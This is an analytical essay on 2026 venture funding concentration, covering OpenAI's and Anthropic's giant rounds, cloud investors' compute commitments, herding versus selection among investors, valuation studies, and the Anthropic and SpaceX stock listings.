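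Amazon finished paying for its investment in OpenAI within months. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, citing Amazon's next quarterly filing, reports that the company invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion soon afterwards. Amazon now owns about 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Lee (2026) in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*.

PitchBook counts the whole round in the first quarter. Counting Amazon's $35 billion in the quarters when Amazon paid it would lower first-quarter US venture investment by 13 percent, from $267.2 billion to $232.2 billion, and reduce the top-five share from 73 to 69 percent.

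### Anthropic's $65 billion round

The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led Anthropic's Series H, which it raised on May 28, 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Few startups reach a Series H, according to Fortune (2026).

The total includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to Anthropic (2026). The announcement doesn't name the source of the other $10 billion, but it was probably Google. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April, with $10 billion due immediately.

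The two rounds had very different backers:

| Source of money | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip companies with known amounts | $80 billion (66%) | $15 billion (23%) |
| SoftBank | $30 billion (25%) | – |
| All other investors | $12 billion (10%) | $50 billion (77%) |

The last row still includes some technology companies, because Microsoft and three memory-chip makers (Micron, Samsung and SK hynix) invested undisclosed amounts. But most of the investors named in Anthropic's announcement are investment firms.

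Anthropic also has conditional money, but left it out of the headline. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie its remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. In its quarterly report, Amazon (2026) describes a financing arrangement of up to $20 billion, none of which was available at the start. Anthropic can draw on it only as Amazon delivers computing capacity that Anthropic has to pay for.

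Amazon's $5 billion in the Series H reduced that arrangement to $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The Anthropic and OpenAI rounds were closer in size than their announced totals. Anthropic's total would have been $110 billion instead of $65 billion if it had included conditional money, as OpenAI did, while OpenAI's would have been $87 billion without it.

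### Money that comes back as sales

Both labs buy computing from their investors. The table compares what three cloud companies have invested with what the labs have promised to spend:

| Lab and supplier | Supplier's investment | Lab's promised spending | Spending ÷ investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Amazon | $50 billion | $138 billion | 2.8 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | $18 billion | At least $110.0 billion | 6.1 |
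| Anthropic and Google | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 3.7 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | 9.0 |

OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract, according to its joint announcement with Amazon. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums for Anthropic, which run until 2033 or 2036. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the amounts that Amazon and Google invested. Microsoft's figure is the maximum it promised when announcing its partnership with Anthropic in November 2025. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI also came with commitments to use Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

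Every spending commitment is larger than the investment beside it, but this doesn't mean the investors are simply getting their own money back. Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, as Mowshowitz noted, so customers' payments have covered most of its computing so far. OpenAI relies more on investors. Its revenue was $2 billion in March, a rate of $24 billion a year, and Epoch AI expects it to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Unless revenue grows very fast, investors or lenders will have to cover much of the difference.

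The cloud companies also keep a fee on each sale of the labs' models through their marketplaces. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

A supplier may therefore be willing to pay more for a lab's shares than a venture fund would. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the company's cloud, and the service costs the company $6 billion to provide. The company has then acquired $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. It gets this discount only if the capacity would otherwise have stood idle, since another customer might have paid the full $10 billion for it. In 2026 Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing, so idle capacity was probably scarce.

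A long contract with a large customer is still worth something to a supplier, but a small startup can't offer one. A company that spends $50,000 a year on computing gives Amazon almost no commercial reason to buy its shares.

Rijo reports that Broadcom, which designs chips, will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. After five years, $1 billion of rent would have become a debt of $1.56 billion. PitchBook leaves out debt-only financings, so these notes may never appear in its venture totals.

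The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, looked at earlier deals of this kind in its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents from all five companies.

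FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, some rights to revenue, and varying rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' choices. The contracts also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and engineers, and harder for the partnered developers to change clouds. The partnerships could also give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

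The staff report describes these as risks and does not measure whether other startups lost funding. Some of the risks remain. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, said in November 2026 that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports.

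### Investors from outside venture capital

Technology companies invest their own cash or borrowed money, so they don't compete with venture funds for commitments from pension funds. They often accept nonvoting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google owned 28 percent of Anthropic when it listed, all of it in that class.

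Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings, which often come from oil or foreign currency reserves. Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, and MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, all joined Anthropic's Series H. GIC and the investment firm Coatue had led the company's $30 billion Series G in February, according to Anthropic. A sovereign fund can invest several billion dollars on its own and wait many years for an exit. Many of these funds also invest in startups indirectly, as limited partners in venture funds.

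Mutual funds pool ordinary people's savings and normally let them withdraw money on any business day. American rules limit hard-to-sell investments, such as startup shares, to 15 percent of a mutual fund's assets. The mutual fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price invested in both labs. Hedge funds serve richer clients and can restrict withdrawals. PitchBook found hedge funds missing from the venture market in late 2025, but firms that run them, including Coatue and D1, joined both giant rounds a few months later.

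Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng studied how mutual funds invest in unicorns in *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* (2021). They used the companies' legal charters, which set out the rights attached to each class of shares, to compare rounds with and without mutual funds. They also found that larger funds and those with steadier money from savers were more likely to invest.

The mutual funds rarely sat on boards and had weaker claims to cash than venture firms did. But they asked for stronger redemption rights, which let an investor make the company buy back its shares. This makes sense because a mutual fund's own savers can withdraw at any time. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of mutual funds from the kinds of company they choose, but it suggests that they are poor substitutes for a seed investor who spends hours advising founders.

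### Why companies raise so much without listing

A company that needed hundreds of millions of dollars once had few choices besides the stock market. In the United States, the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 made it easier to raise such sums privately. Before the act, a startup that sold shares privately to investors in several states had to follow each state's rules. The act replaced most of those rules with a single federal exemption. It also let private funds take money from far more than 100 wealthy or institutional investors without registering as investment companies, which made very large funds practical.

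Ewens and Farre-Mensa tested the effect in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020) by comparing late-stage startups with early-stage ones before and after the law. Early-stage startups make a reasonable comparison group because they usually raise small sums from a few local investors, so the state rules had hardly affected them. After 1996, late-stage startups became more likely to raise money from investors in other states, relative to early-stage startups.

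Ewens and Farre-Mensa conclude that the law was one of several causes of the fall in stock-market listings. They think founders often prefer to stay private because it lets them keep more control, and that the larger supply of private money gave them the bargaining power to do so. They don't think the stock market stopped working for young companies. A weakness of the comparison is that the dot-com boom began at about the same time as the law and may have affected late-stage startups more.

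A 1996 law helps explain why a company could raise $122 billion without going public, but it can't explain why the largest rounds grew so much in 2025 and 2026.

Measured concentration can increase just because large companies go public later. When a company raises $10 billion privately, total private investment and the mega-round share both rise, whereas raising the same amount on the stock market changes neither.

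Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 has the opposite effect. It raised $81.3 billion, and several suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement at the same price. The $81.3 billion equals almost 80 percent of all US venture investment in the third quarter, but venture databases will record an exit and no new round. Anthropic was only five years old, so it had not stayed private for long, but it was already enormous when it listed.

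### The case that nothing was displaced

Kyle Stanford of PitchBook argued in December 2025 that the four largest US deals of that year "likely are not diverting funds" from others. The deals were worth $40 billion, $14.8 billion, $13 billion and $10 billion. Stanford reasoned that much of the money came from large technology companies that were spending freely on AI. If Amazon had not invested in OpenAI, it would probably have built more data centers or kept the cash rather than invest in 10,000 seed companies.

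The argument fits OpenAI's 2026 round better than some of the deals it was written about. Meta alone paid the $14.8 billion for its stake in Scale AI, but SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round, and investment firms led Anthropic's $13 billion round. SoftBank has backed hundreds of startups through its Vision Funds, so some of its money might well have gone to other young companies otherwise.

Technology companies' budgets also have limits. Amazon had $143.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, and it promised OpenAI about a third of that amount. Still, a tighter budget would first affect Amazon's other large projects and would make little difference to a startup seeking $3 million.

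In the same PitchBook note, however, Stanford warns that "growth dollars" are going to fewer companies, which increases the risk to future returns. So even if the largest rounds take no money from seed companies, they might leave less for an established startup that needs $200 million.

### The case for displacement

At least 13 of the 28 investors that OpenAI named in March, including Sequoia, Insight, Temasek and Fidelity, also appear in Anthropic's announcement two months later. Sequoia also makes seed investments, and money that a fund puts into Anthropic can't go to a seed company. Large firms often keep separate funds for early and late investments, which limits the direct effect on seed funding, but both kinds of fund may raise money from the same limited partners.

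Investors other than SoftBank and the technology companies whose contributions are known supplied about $62 billion across the two rounds. That is more than the $51.4 billion raised in all US rounds under $100 million in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of the $62 billion would otherwise have gone to those smaller rounds, they would have received 12 percent more. Stanford could therefore be right about most of the money, even if small startups lost a meaningful amount.

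Most of the $62 billion probably had no such alternative use. Mutual funds seldom make seed investments, and the individuals who bought OpenAI shares through their banks might have bought listed shares instead. Other late-stage companies, especially those outside AI, are most likely to lose funding because they seek money from the same growth investors.

A giant round can also affect small startups through the limited partners who invest in venture funds. The University of California's investment office, which also manages an endowment, is among OpenAI's named investors. If an endowment sets aside $1 billion a year for startups and spends $300 million of it on OpenAI shares, it has $700 million left for venture funds.

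Gains on earlier investments can also use up an investor's budget for venture capital. Suppose a pension fund with $10 billion wants to keep 10 percent in venture capital, and its $1 billion of venture investments doubles in value on paper. It now has $2 billion out of $11 billion in venture capital, or 18 percent, and may stop making new commitments until it can sell some of its holdings. Anthropic's listing should eventually ease this problem for its shareholders.

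Giant rounds may also hurt small startups without taking any of their funding, because labs use the money to bid for engineers and computing power. A startup with $3 million and five engineers earning $200,000 each has enough to pay them for three years. If competition from the labs raises salaries to $300,000, the money lasts two years. The startup then has to raise a larger round or raise the next one sooner, and some ideas are no longer worth funding.

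### What would settle the question?

The existing totals are only weak evidence about whether the largest rounds displace smaller ones. If displacement were very large, the money in smaller rounds should have shrunk since 2023, but it has held steady. However, AI has also created many new opportunities for small companies, so funding for them might have grown if the giant rounds had not happened.

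Following individual investors would be more informative. Suppose venture firms that joined the giant rounds each made 20 first investments a year before and 14 after, while similar firms that stayed out went from 20 to 19. The giant rounds would then appear to have reduced first investments by five a year at each firm that joined.

However, the firms that joined may already have been moving toward later stages, so a good study would need a reason for joining that was unrelated to a firm's plans. Anthropic's valuation may provide one, because it rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and earlier shareholders had to decide quickly whether to invest much more money or accept a smaller stake. A researcher could compare these shareholders with similar investors that had narrowly missed out on investing in Anthropic earlier.

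The study would also have to follow the startups, because a startup that one investor turns down may get funding from another, and the first investor's records wouldn't show that. Records of limited partners' commitments would help too, because they could show whether institutions that bought shares in the labs directly then committed less to small venture funds. Neither Chernenko and colleagues nor Ewens and Farre-Mensa tested any of this.

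A rising top-five share is a poor guide to a small startup's chances, because the share can rise whether or not large rounds take money from smaller ones. Suppose ordinary rounds receive $70 billion and a technology company then puts $120 billion into one lab. The lab's round makes up 63 percent of the total, and other startups still receive $70 billion. If $10 billion of the $120 billion had come out of ordinary rounds instead, the lab's share would be only slightly higher, at 67 percent, but other startups would have lost a seventh of their funding.

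Excluding the $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia lowers the top-five share for the first quarter of 2026 from 73 to 62 percent. The dollars going to smaller rounds and the number of first financings measure more directly what small startups receive, although neither shows what those startups would have received without the giant rounds.

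## Are investors picking likely winners or following one another?

Investors are probably doing both. Those in late rounds can check revenue and customers before they pay, and investments in expensive rounds have usually failed less often than investments in cheap ones. Copying more plausibly explains billion-dollar first rounds, where investors have little to check. Anthropic's listing left its private investors with large paper profits, but whether they paid a sensible price depends on what the company eventually earns.

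### Why one company can matter more than the rest of a fund

An investor in a startup can lose only the money they put in, while the possible gain has no limit. Stanford reports that around 80 percent of venture investments return no more than the amount invested, and less than 5 percent return 20 times that amount or more.

A Pareto distribution is a common way to describe outcomes this unequal. The chance that an investment returns more than x is:

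P(return > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible return, and α determines how quickly large returns become rare. If α is greater than 1, the most successful fraction p of investments earns this share of the total:

p^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 1.2 the exponent is 1/6, so the top 1 percent of investments earn 0.01^(1/6), or 46 percent of everything. At α = 2 they earn 10 percent:

| Share of all returns | α = 1.2 | α = 2 |
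|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of investments | 46% | 10% |
| Top 10% of investments | 68% | 32% |

PitchBook's two figures are too coarse to show which value of α fits venture capital. Suppose returns on the fifth of investments that made a profit follow a Pareto distribution starting at the amount invested. At α = 1.2, about 0.55 percent of all investments would return 20 times the money or more, and at α = 2, about 0.05 percent would. Both shares are under 5 percent, so both values fit PitchBook's figures. Stanford also warns that these figures come from a fairly diversified market and would probably change in a concentrated one.

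The sums at stake explain some of investors' behavior. No venture investor held more than 5 percent of Anthropic when it listed, according to Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026), but even 1 percent was worth $15 billion at the offer price, enough to pay back a $5 billion fund three times over. Some fear of missing out is reasonable, because turning down such a company costs far more than backing a failure.

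### Unequal returns don't by themselves justify big bets

If a few companies will take most of the profit and early leads last, it makes sense for investors to put most of their money into the leaders. Frontier AI may be such a market, because labs compete on quality and few can afford to keep up. But this strategy also depends on investors recognizing the leaders in time.

Suppose an investor has $50 million and a choice of 50 startups. One will return 100 times the money invested in it, and the other 49 will return nothing.

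| Approach | Chance of backing the winner | Return if the winner is included | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in each of the 50 | 100% | 2 times | 2 times |
| $5 million in each of 10, chosen at random | 20% | 10 times | 2 times |
| $5 million in each of 10, chosen by an expert who never misses the winner | 100% | 10 times | 10 times |
| The same 10, after their prices have risen fivefold | 100% | 2 times | 2 times |

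When investors can't tell the startups apart, concentrating their money adds an 80 percent chance of losing everything without raising the average return. Very unequal returns are then a reason to make many small bets. If every investor can identify the same ten startups, they bid up the prices, which removes the advantage of picking them.

Investors can get around the problem by making many small first investments and saving large sums for the companies that do well. This would produce a growing number of first financings together with very large follow-on rounds, which is roughly what has happened in the United States since 2024. Anthropic fits this pattern, since its later investors had plenty of evidence that it was doing well. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that its revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in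 the same period of 2026.

Investors in the billion-dollar first rounds at labs such as Mirendil and Thinking Machines Lab had no results from the companies to check, so waiting for results doesn't explain these rounds. They were judging mainly the founders. That may still be careful selection, since few people have led the training of frontier models.

Many investors also joined the giant rounds of both leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. They seem to have bet that frontier AI will be profitable, without trying to predict which lab will win.

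### How sensible investors end up copying

Herding means investing because others have invested, whatever one's own research suggests. It doesn't require anyone to be foolish.

Suppose half of all startups are good, and an investor who studies one judges it correctly 70 percent of the time. Two well-known firms study a startup separately, and both invest. A third investor studies it and concludes that it is bad. But two favorable opinions outweigh one unfavorable one, and the startup still has a 70 percent chance of being good, so the third investor also invests, and the fourth and fifth reason the same way.

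In what economists call an information cascade, later investors follow earlier ones instead of relying on their own judgment. A round may end up with 20 investors whose decisions rest on only two independent opinions. If each opinion has a 30 percent chance of being favorable when the startup is bad, both will be favorable for 9 percent of bad startups (0.3 × 0.3), and no later investor will correct the mistake.

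Career concerns add to the pressure to follow other investors. A partner who turned down Anthropic has to explain that decision to limited partners for years, but can blame the market after losing money alongside the most famous firms.

Investors who copy one another can also help the company they back succeed. A lab with $10 billion can rent more computing power and hire better-known researchers than an equally good lab with $100 million. If the richer lab wins, its backers will look like good judges, although it may have won because of their money.

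*A Fork in the Road*, a PitchBook report (Hu, Ostroff and colleagues, 2025), describes earlier waves of venture money into social software, transport technology and crypto, all smaller than the AI wave. A wave doesn't prove that investors are copying one another, because they could each have noticed the same promising technology independently.

### Does more money simply raise prices?

If investors compete for a limited number of startups, new money may raise prices instead of funding more companies. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner tested this in *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), using more than 4,000 venture investments made between 1987 and 1995. They compared the valuation in each round with how much money had recently flowed into venture funds, adjusting for the company's characteristics and stock prices in its industry.

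Gompers and Lerner found that when inflows to venture funds doubled, valuations rose 7 to 21 percent. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture capital. If investors had paid more because startups had become better, startups funded when valuations were high should have succeeded more often, but the study found no link between higher valuations and later success.

Wincek of Renegade Partners described much the same pressure to Chittum in November 2026, saying that "the supply of capital has never been larger". Wincek added that the difference between a $10 million and a $50 million check is trivial for a firm that invests at every stage.

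But the effect that Gompers and Lerner measured is too small to explain recent prices. US venture funds raised money almost twice as fast in the first nine months of 2026 as in 2025, which by Gompers and Lerner's estimate would raise valuations by at most about a fifth. The median valuation of AI companies at Series D and later almost tripled, from $1.34 billion in 2025 (Hu and colleagues) to $3.95 billion in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Even at the top of the estimated range, funds would have to raise more than 50 times as much money to triple valuations.

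The comparison is imperfect because technology companies and sovereign wealth funds invest money that doesn't pass through venture funds, and because the companies raising late rounds in 2026 were not the same as in 2025. Still, investors must also have come to expect much larger profits from these companies, rightly or wrongly.

In 2025, the median AI company was worth $16.0 million at seed, compared with $15.3 million for other companies. At Series D and later, it was worth more than three times as much as the others. This suggests that investors weren't simply paying for the word "AI", which should have produced a larger premium at seed, when companies have nothing to show.

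At Series A, AI companies were worth 37 percent more than other companies in 2025 and about twice as much as other companies in 2026. At Series D and later, their valuations reached 6.6 times those of other companies. The 2026 figures fit herding better than the 2025 figures did, because investors now pay a large premium for AI companies with much shorter records.

### Have expensive rounds turned out better?

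If high prices came only from copying, expensive companies should fail about as often as cheap ones. Hu and colleagues sorted rounds by valuation, comparing each company only with others at the same stage and from the same years. Here is the percentage of investments that failed or returned no more than the investor paid:

| Year of investment | Series A, cheapest tenth | Series A, middle | Series A, most expensive tenth | Series D and later, cheapest tenth | Series D and later, middle | Series D and later, most expensive tenth |
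|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 82 | 64 | 66 | 62 | 55 | 75 |
| 2010–2012 | 90 | 72 | 57 | 88 | 50 | 35 |
| 2013–2014 | 93 | 75 | 60 | 70 | 51 | 52 |
| 2015–2017 | 90 | 78 | 62 | 72 | 48 | 31 |
| 2018–2020 | 88 | 73 | 42 | 77 | 36 | 13 |

Expensive companies mostly failed less often, so investors seem to have some ability to recognize better ones. The exception most relevant to 2026 is in the first row. Among companies that raised late rounds between 2006 and 2009, the most expensive did worst, because many were sold or listed during the downturn that followed.

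The last row probably looks too good because it covers only outcomes up to 2025. It leaves out expensive companies that had not yet exited, and some of those will disappoint.

Hu and colleagues conclude that paying more for a startup reduces the risk of failure but also limits the upside. Among about 4,000 investments that ended in an exit, the best-performing tenth of the cheapest Series A rounds multiplied investors' money by at least 4.2 a year, compared with at least 2.5 for the best-performing tenth of the most expensive. Their figures don't show a limited upside for Series D and later, the group that includes the giant AI rounds. There, the expensive rounds had slightly better top results, 2.0 against 1.7.

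Hu and colleagues also estimated how valuable an expensive AI company would have to become to match the best past investments. They multiplied the 90th-percentile valuation in 2025 by the return that the top tenth of investments had earned historically:

| Stage | AI company's valuation | Past top-tenth return | Exit value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $153 million | 11.8 times | $1.8 billion |
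| Series B | $555 million | 5.9 times | $3.3 billion |
| Series C | $1.7 billion | 6.1 times | $10.5 billion |
| Series D and later | $5.1 billion | 3.2 times | $16.5 billion |

The estimate ignores dilution, so the actual requirement is higher. When Hu and colleagues published it, the largest exit of 2025 was that of CoreWeave, a data center company, at $17.1 billion. The listings of 2026 were many times larger, but so were the private valuations before them. Anthropic was valued at $900 billion before its May round added $65 billion, so by the same method it would have to reach about $2.9 trillion.

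### What happened to companies that last raised in 2021?

The boom of 2021 is the most recent one old enough to judge. Dina gives PitchBook's figures for Forge, a marketplace where shareholders resell shares in private companies. The discounts compare resale prices with the company's last funding round:

| Year of last round | Median discount |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 59.1% |
| 2022 | 54.1% |
| 2025 | 4.7% |
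| 2026 | None |

PitchBook's explanation is that buyers have no recent price to refer to and little right to see a company's accounts. Dina goes further and calls the year of the last round the "only difference" between two businesses with the same revenue.

That seems wrong, because successful companies from 2021 have usually raised money again and are now counted under a later year. Suppose 100 companies raised money in 2021. Forty have since raised again at twice their 2021 price, and the other 60 trade at 41 percent of their 2021 price. An investor who put the same amount into all 100 would be about 5 percent ahead.

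The discounts therefore exaggerate how badly the investors of 2021 did, but they do show that a private valuation can stay on the books for years after buyers have stopped believing in it. Companies that raised in 2026 don't trade at a discount, but this is weak evidence that their prices are right, since the 2021 group presumably didn't at first either.

### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, prices rise above what future profits could justify because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. In a December 2025 note, Stanford judged that the venture market was probably in an AI bubble. It cited sharply rising prices, a market split into "AI versus the rest", and investors' envy and fear of missing out on returns.

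These signs are hard to interpret because prices would also rise sharply if AI companies had become far more valuable, and a useful general technology would divide the market in the same way. Envy among investors would be stronger evidence that they are following one another, but Stanford doesn't measure it. It would help to ask investors in a survey whether they had skipped their usual checks to get into a round.

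Stanford also thinks OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI could succeed even if there is a bubble. The railway and internet booms left behind valuable companies but ruined many investors, so AI could prove important even if investors are overpaying. Stanford worries more that the wider market would suffer if the technology fell short of expectations.

Prices rose much further after Stanford's warning. Dina quotes the PitchBook analyst Emily Zheng, who calculated that Anthropic's valuation had grown 5.3-fold in eight months. Anyone who stayed out because of the warning missed those gains, although people who stay out of a bubble also miss gains while prices are rising.

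### What the SpaceX and Anthropic listings can show

A listing lets people outside the private market decide what a company is worth. Two of the most heavily funded companies in AI listed in 2026:

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | June 12 | November 19 |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Previous valuation | About $1.25 trillion (February) | $965 billion (May) |
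| Price on December 4 | $131.29, during trading | $91.88, at the close |
| Change from the offer price | −3% | +11% |

The SpaceX offer figures come from Xinhua's *SpaceX to debut on Nasdaq at 1.77 trln USD valuation* (2026), and SpaceX's December price comes from the Chinese financial site JRJ. Anthropic's closing price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

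SpaceX is the weaker test. Its earlier valuation comes from its merger with xAI, and Elon Musk controlled both companies, so no outside investor negotiated the price. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, which makes it hard to tell how much investors were paying for the AI business. According to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Roadshow Launches at Fixed Price* (2026), the research firm Morningstar valued the whole company at $780 billion shortly before the listing. Buyers in the listing paid more than twice that amount.

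Anthropic's business is almost entirely AI, and outside investors had set its price in May. About $105 billion of the $1.5 trillion presumably came from the listing itself. Without that money, the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, or 45 percent more than in May. By the same rough calculation, its shares would have to fall to about $57 before May's investors lost money on paper. Those who bought in February, at a valuation of $380 billion, had more than tripled their money.

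This supports the selection argument. Outside buyers were willing to pay more, so the private investors had not just bid up the price among themselves. The $1.4 trillion is also more than all private investment in AI companies from 2018 to 2025, which was under $1 trillion in Stanford HAI's data. One winner can therefore outweigh a great many failures, even though founders and employees own part of the $1.4 trillion.

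But the buyers of listed shares may share the private investors' enthusiasm. The public offering included only about 5 percent of the company's shares, so a fairly small group of buyers set the value of the rest. Some also bought without judging the price, because index funds have to hold whatever is in an index. These funds could take up to 30 percent of the offered shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

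Trading since then shows how uncertain the price is. The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), then closed the first day just above $97. On November 24 they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The fall from the high to the low erased about $700 billion of value within a week. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) noted that the cause of the November 24 drop was not immediately clear.

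A fall below the offer price is a poor predictor of how a stock will perform later. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on the second trading day in 2012, and SpaceX's fell below theirs after about a month. Even a few months may be too short to judge a stock. Among seven venture-backed companies that had listed by August 2025, Hu and colleagues found that the median stock trailed an index of growth stocks by 3 percent after 60 days and by 25 percent after 120.

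Profits would be a better test, but they will take years to appear. When Anthropic's shares first fell below the offer price, the company was still worth roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. Scaling up PitchBook's estimate for the May valuation implies that a company worth $1.5 trillion would need yearly revenue of about $540 billion to $700 billion by 2030.

Anthropic is also one of the most successful companies in the market, and successful companies are the ones that go public. Its investors' gains don't show how the other companies that raised mega-rounds will do. A fair test would cover every company that raised a mega-round in 2025 or 2026, including the failures.

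### What the autumn fall in AI shares can show

AI shares fell sharply while Anthropic was preparing to list. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, lost 5.5 percent on November 5, ending the day about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq had not recovered by December 4.

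Oreskovic mentions two reasons for investors' unease: a change of leadership at Nvidia and growing public opposition to data centers. The opposition could reduce what AI companies earn by limiting how much computing they have to sell. The leadership change is weak evidence of whether venture investors chose the right startups.

A general fall in the value of AI companies tests whether they were too expensive as a group, but not whether investors chose well among them, because careful and careless choices lose value together. Comparing companies is more useful for that. On December 4, Anthropic's shares rose 11 percent while SpaceX's were down more than 5 percent, so buyers were at least distinguishing between AI companies, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

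The fall also cannot yet show what private investments are worth. A private company's official valuation usually changes only when it raises money, so valuations from early 2026 will look intact until those companies need another round. Resale prices should react sooner. If the median resale discount on companies that last raised in 2026 grows from zero toward the 50 or 60 percent seen at older companies, it will mean buyers think the private investors overpaid.
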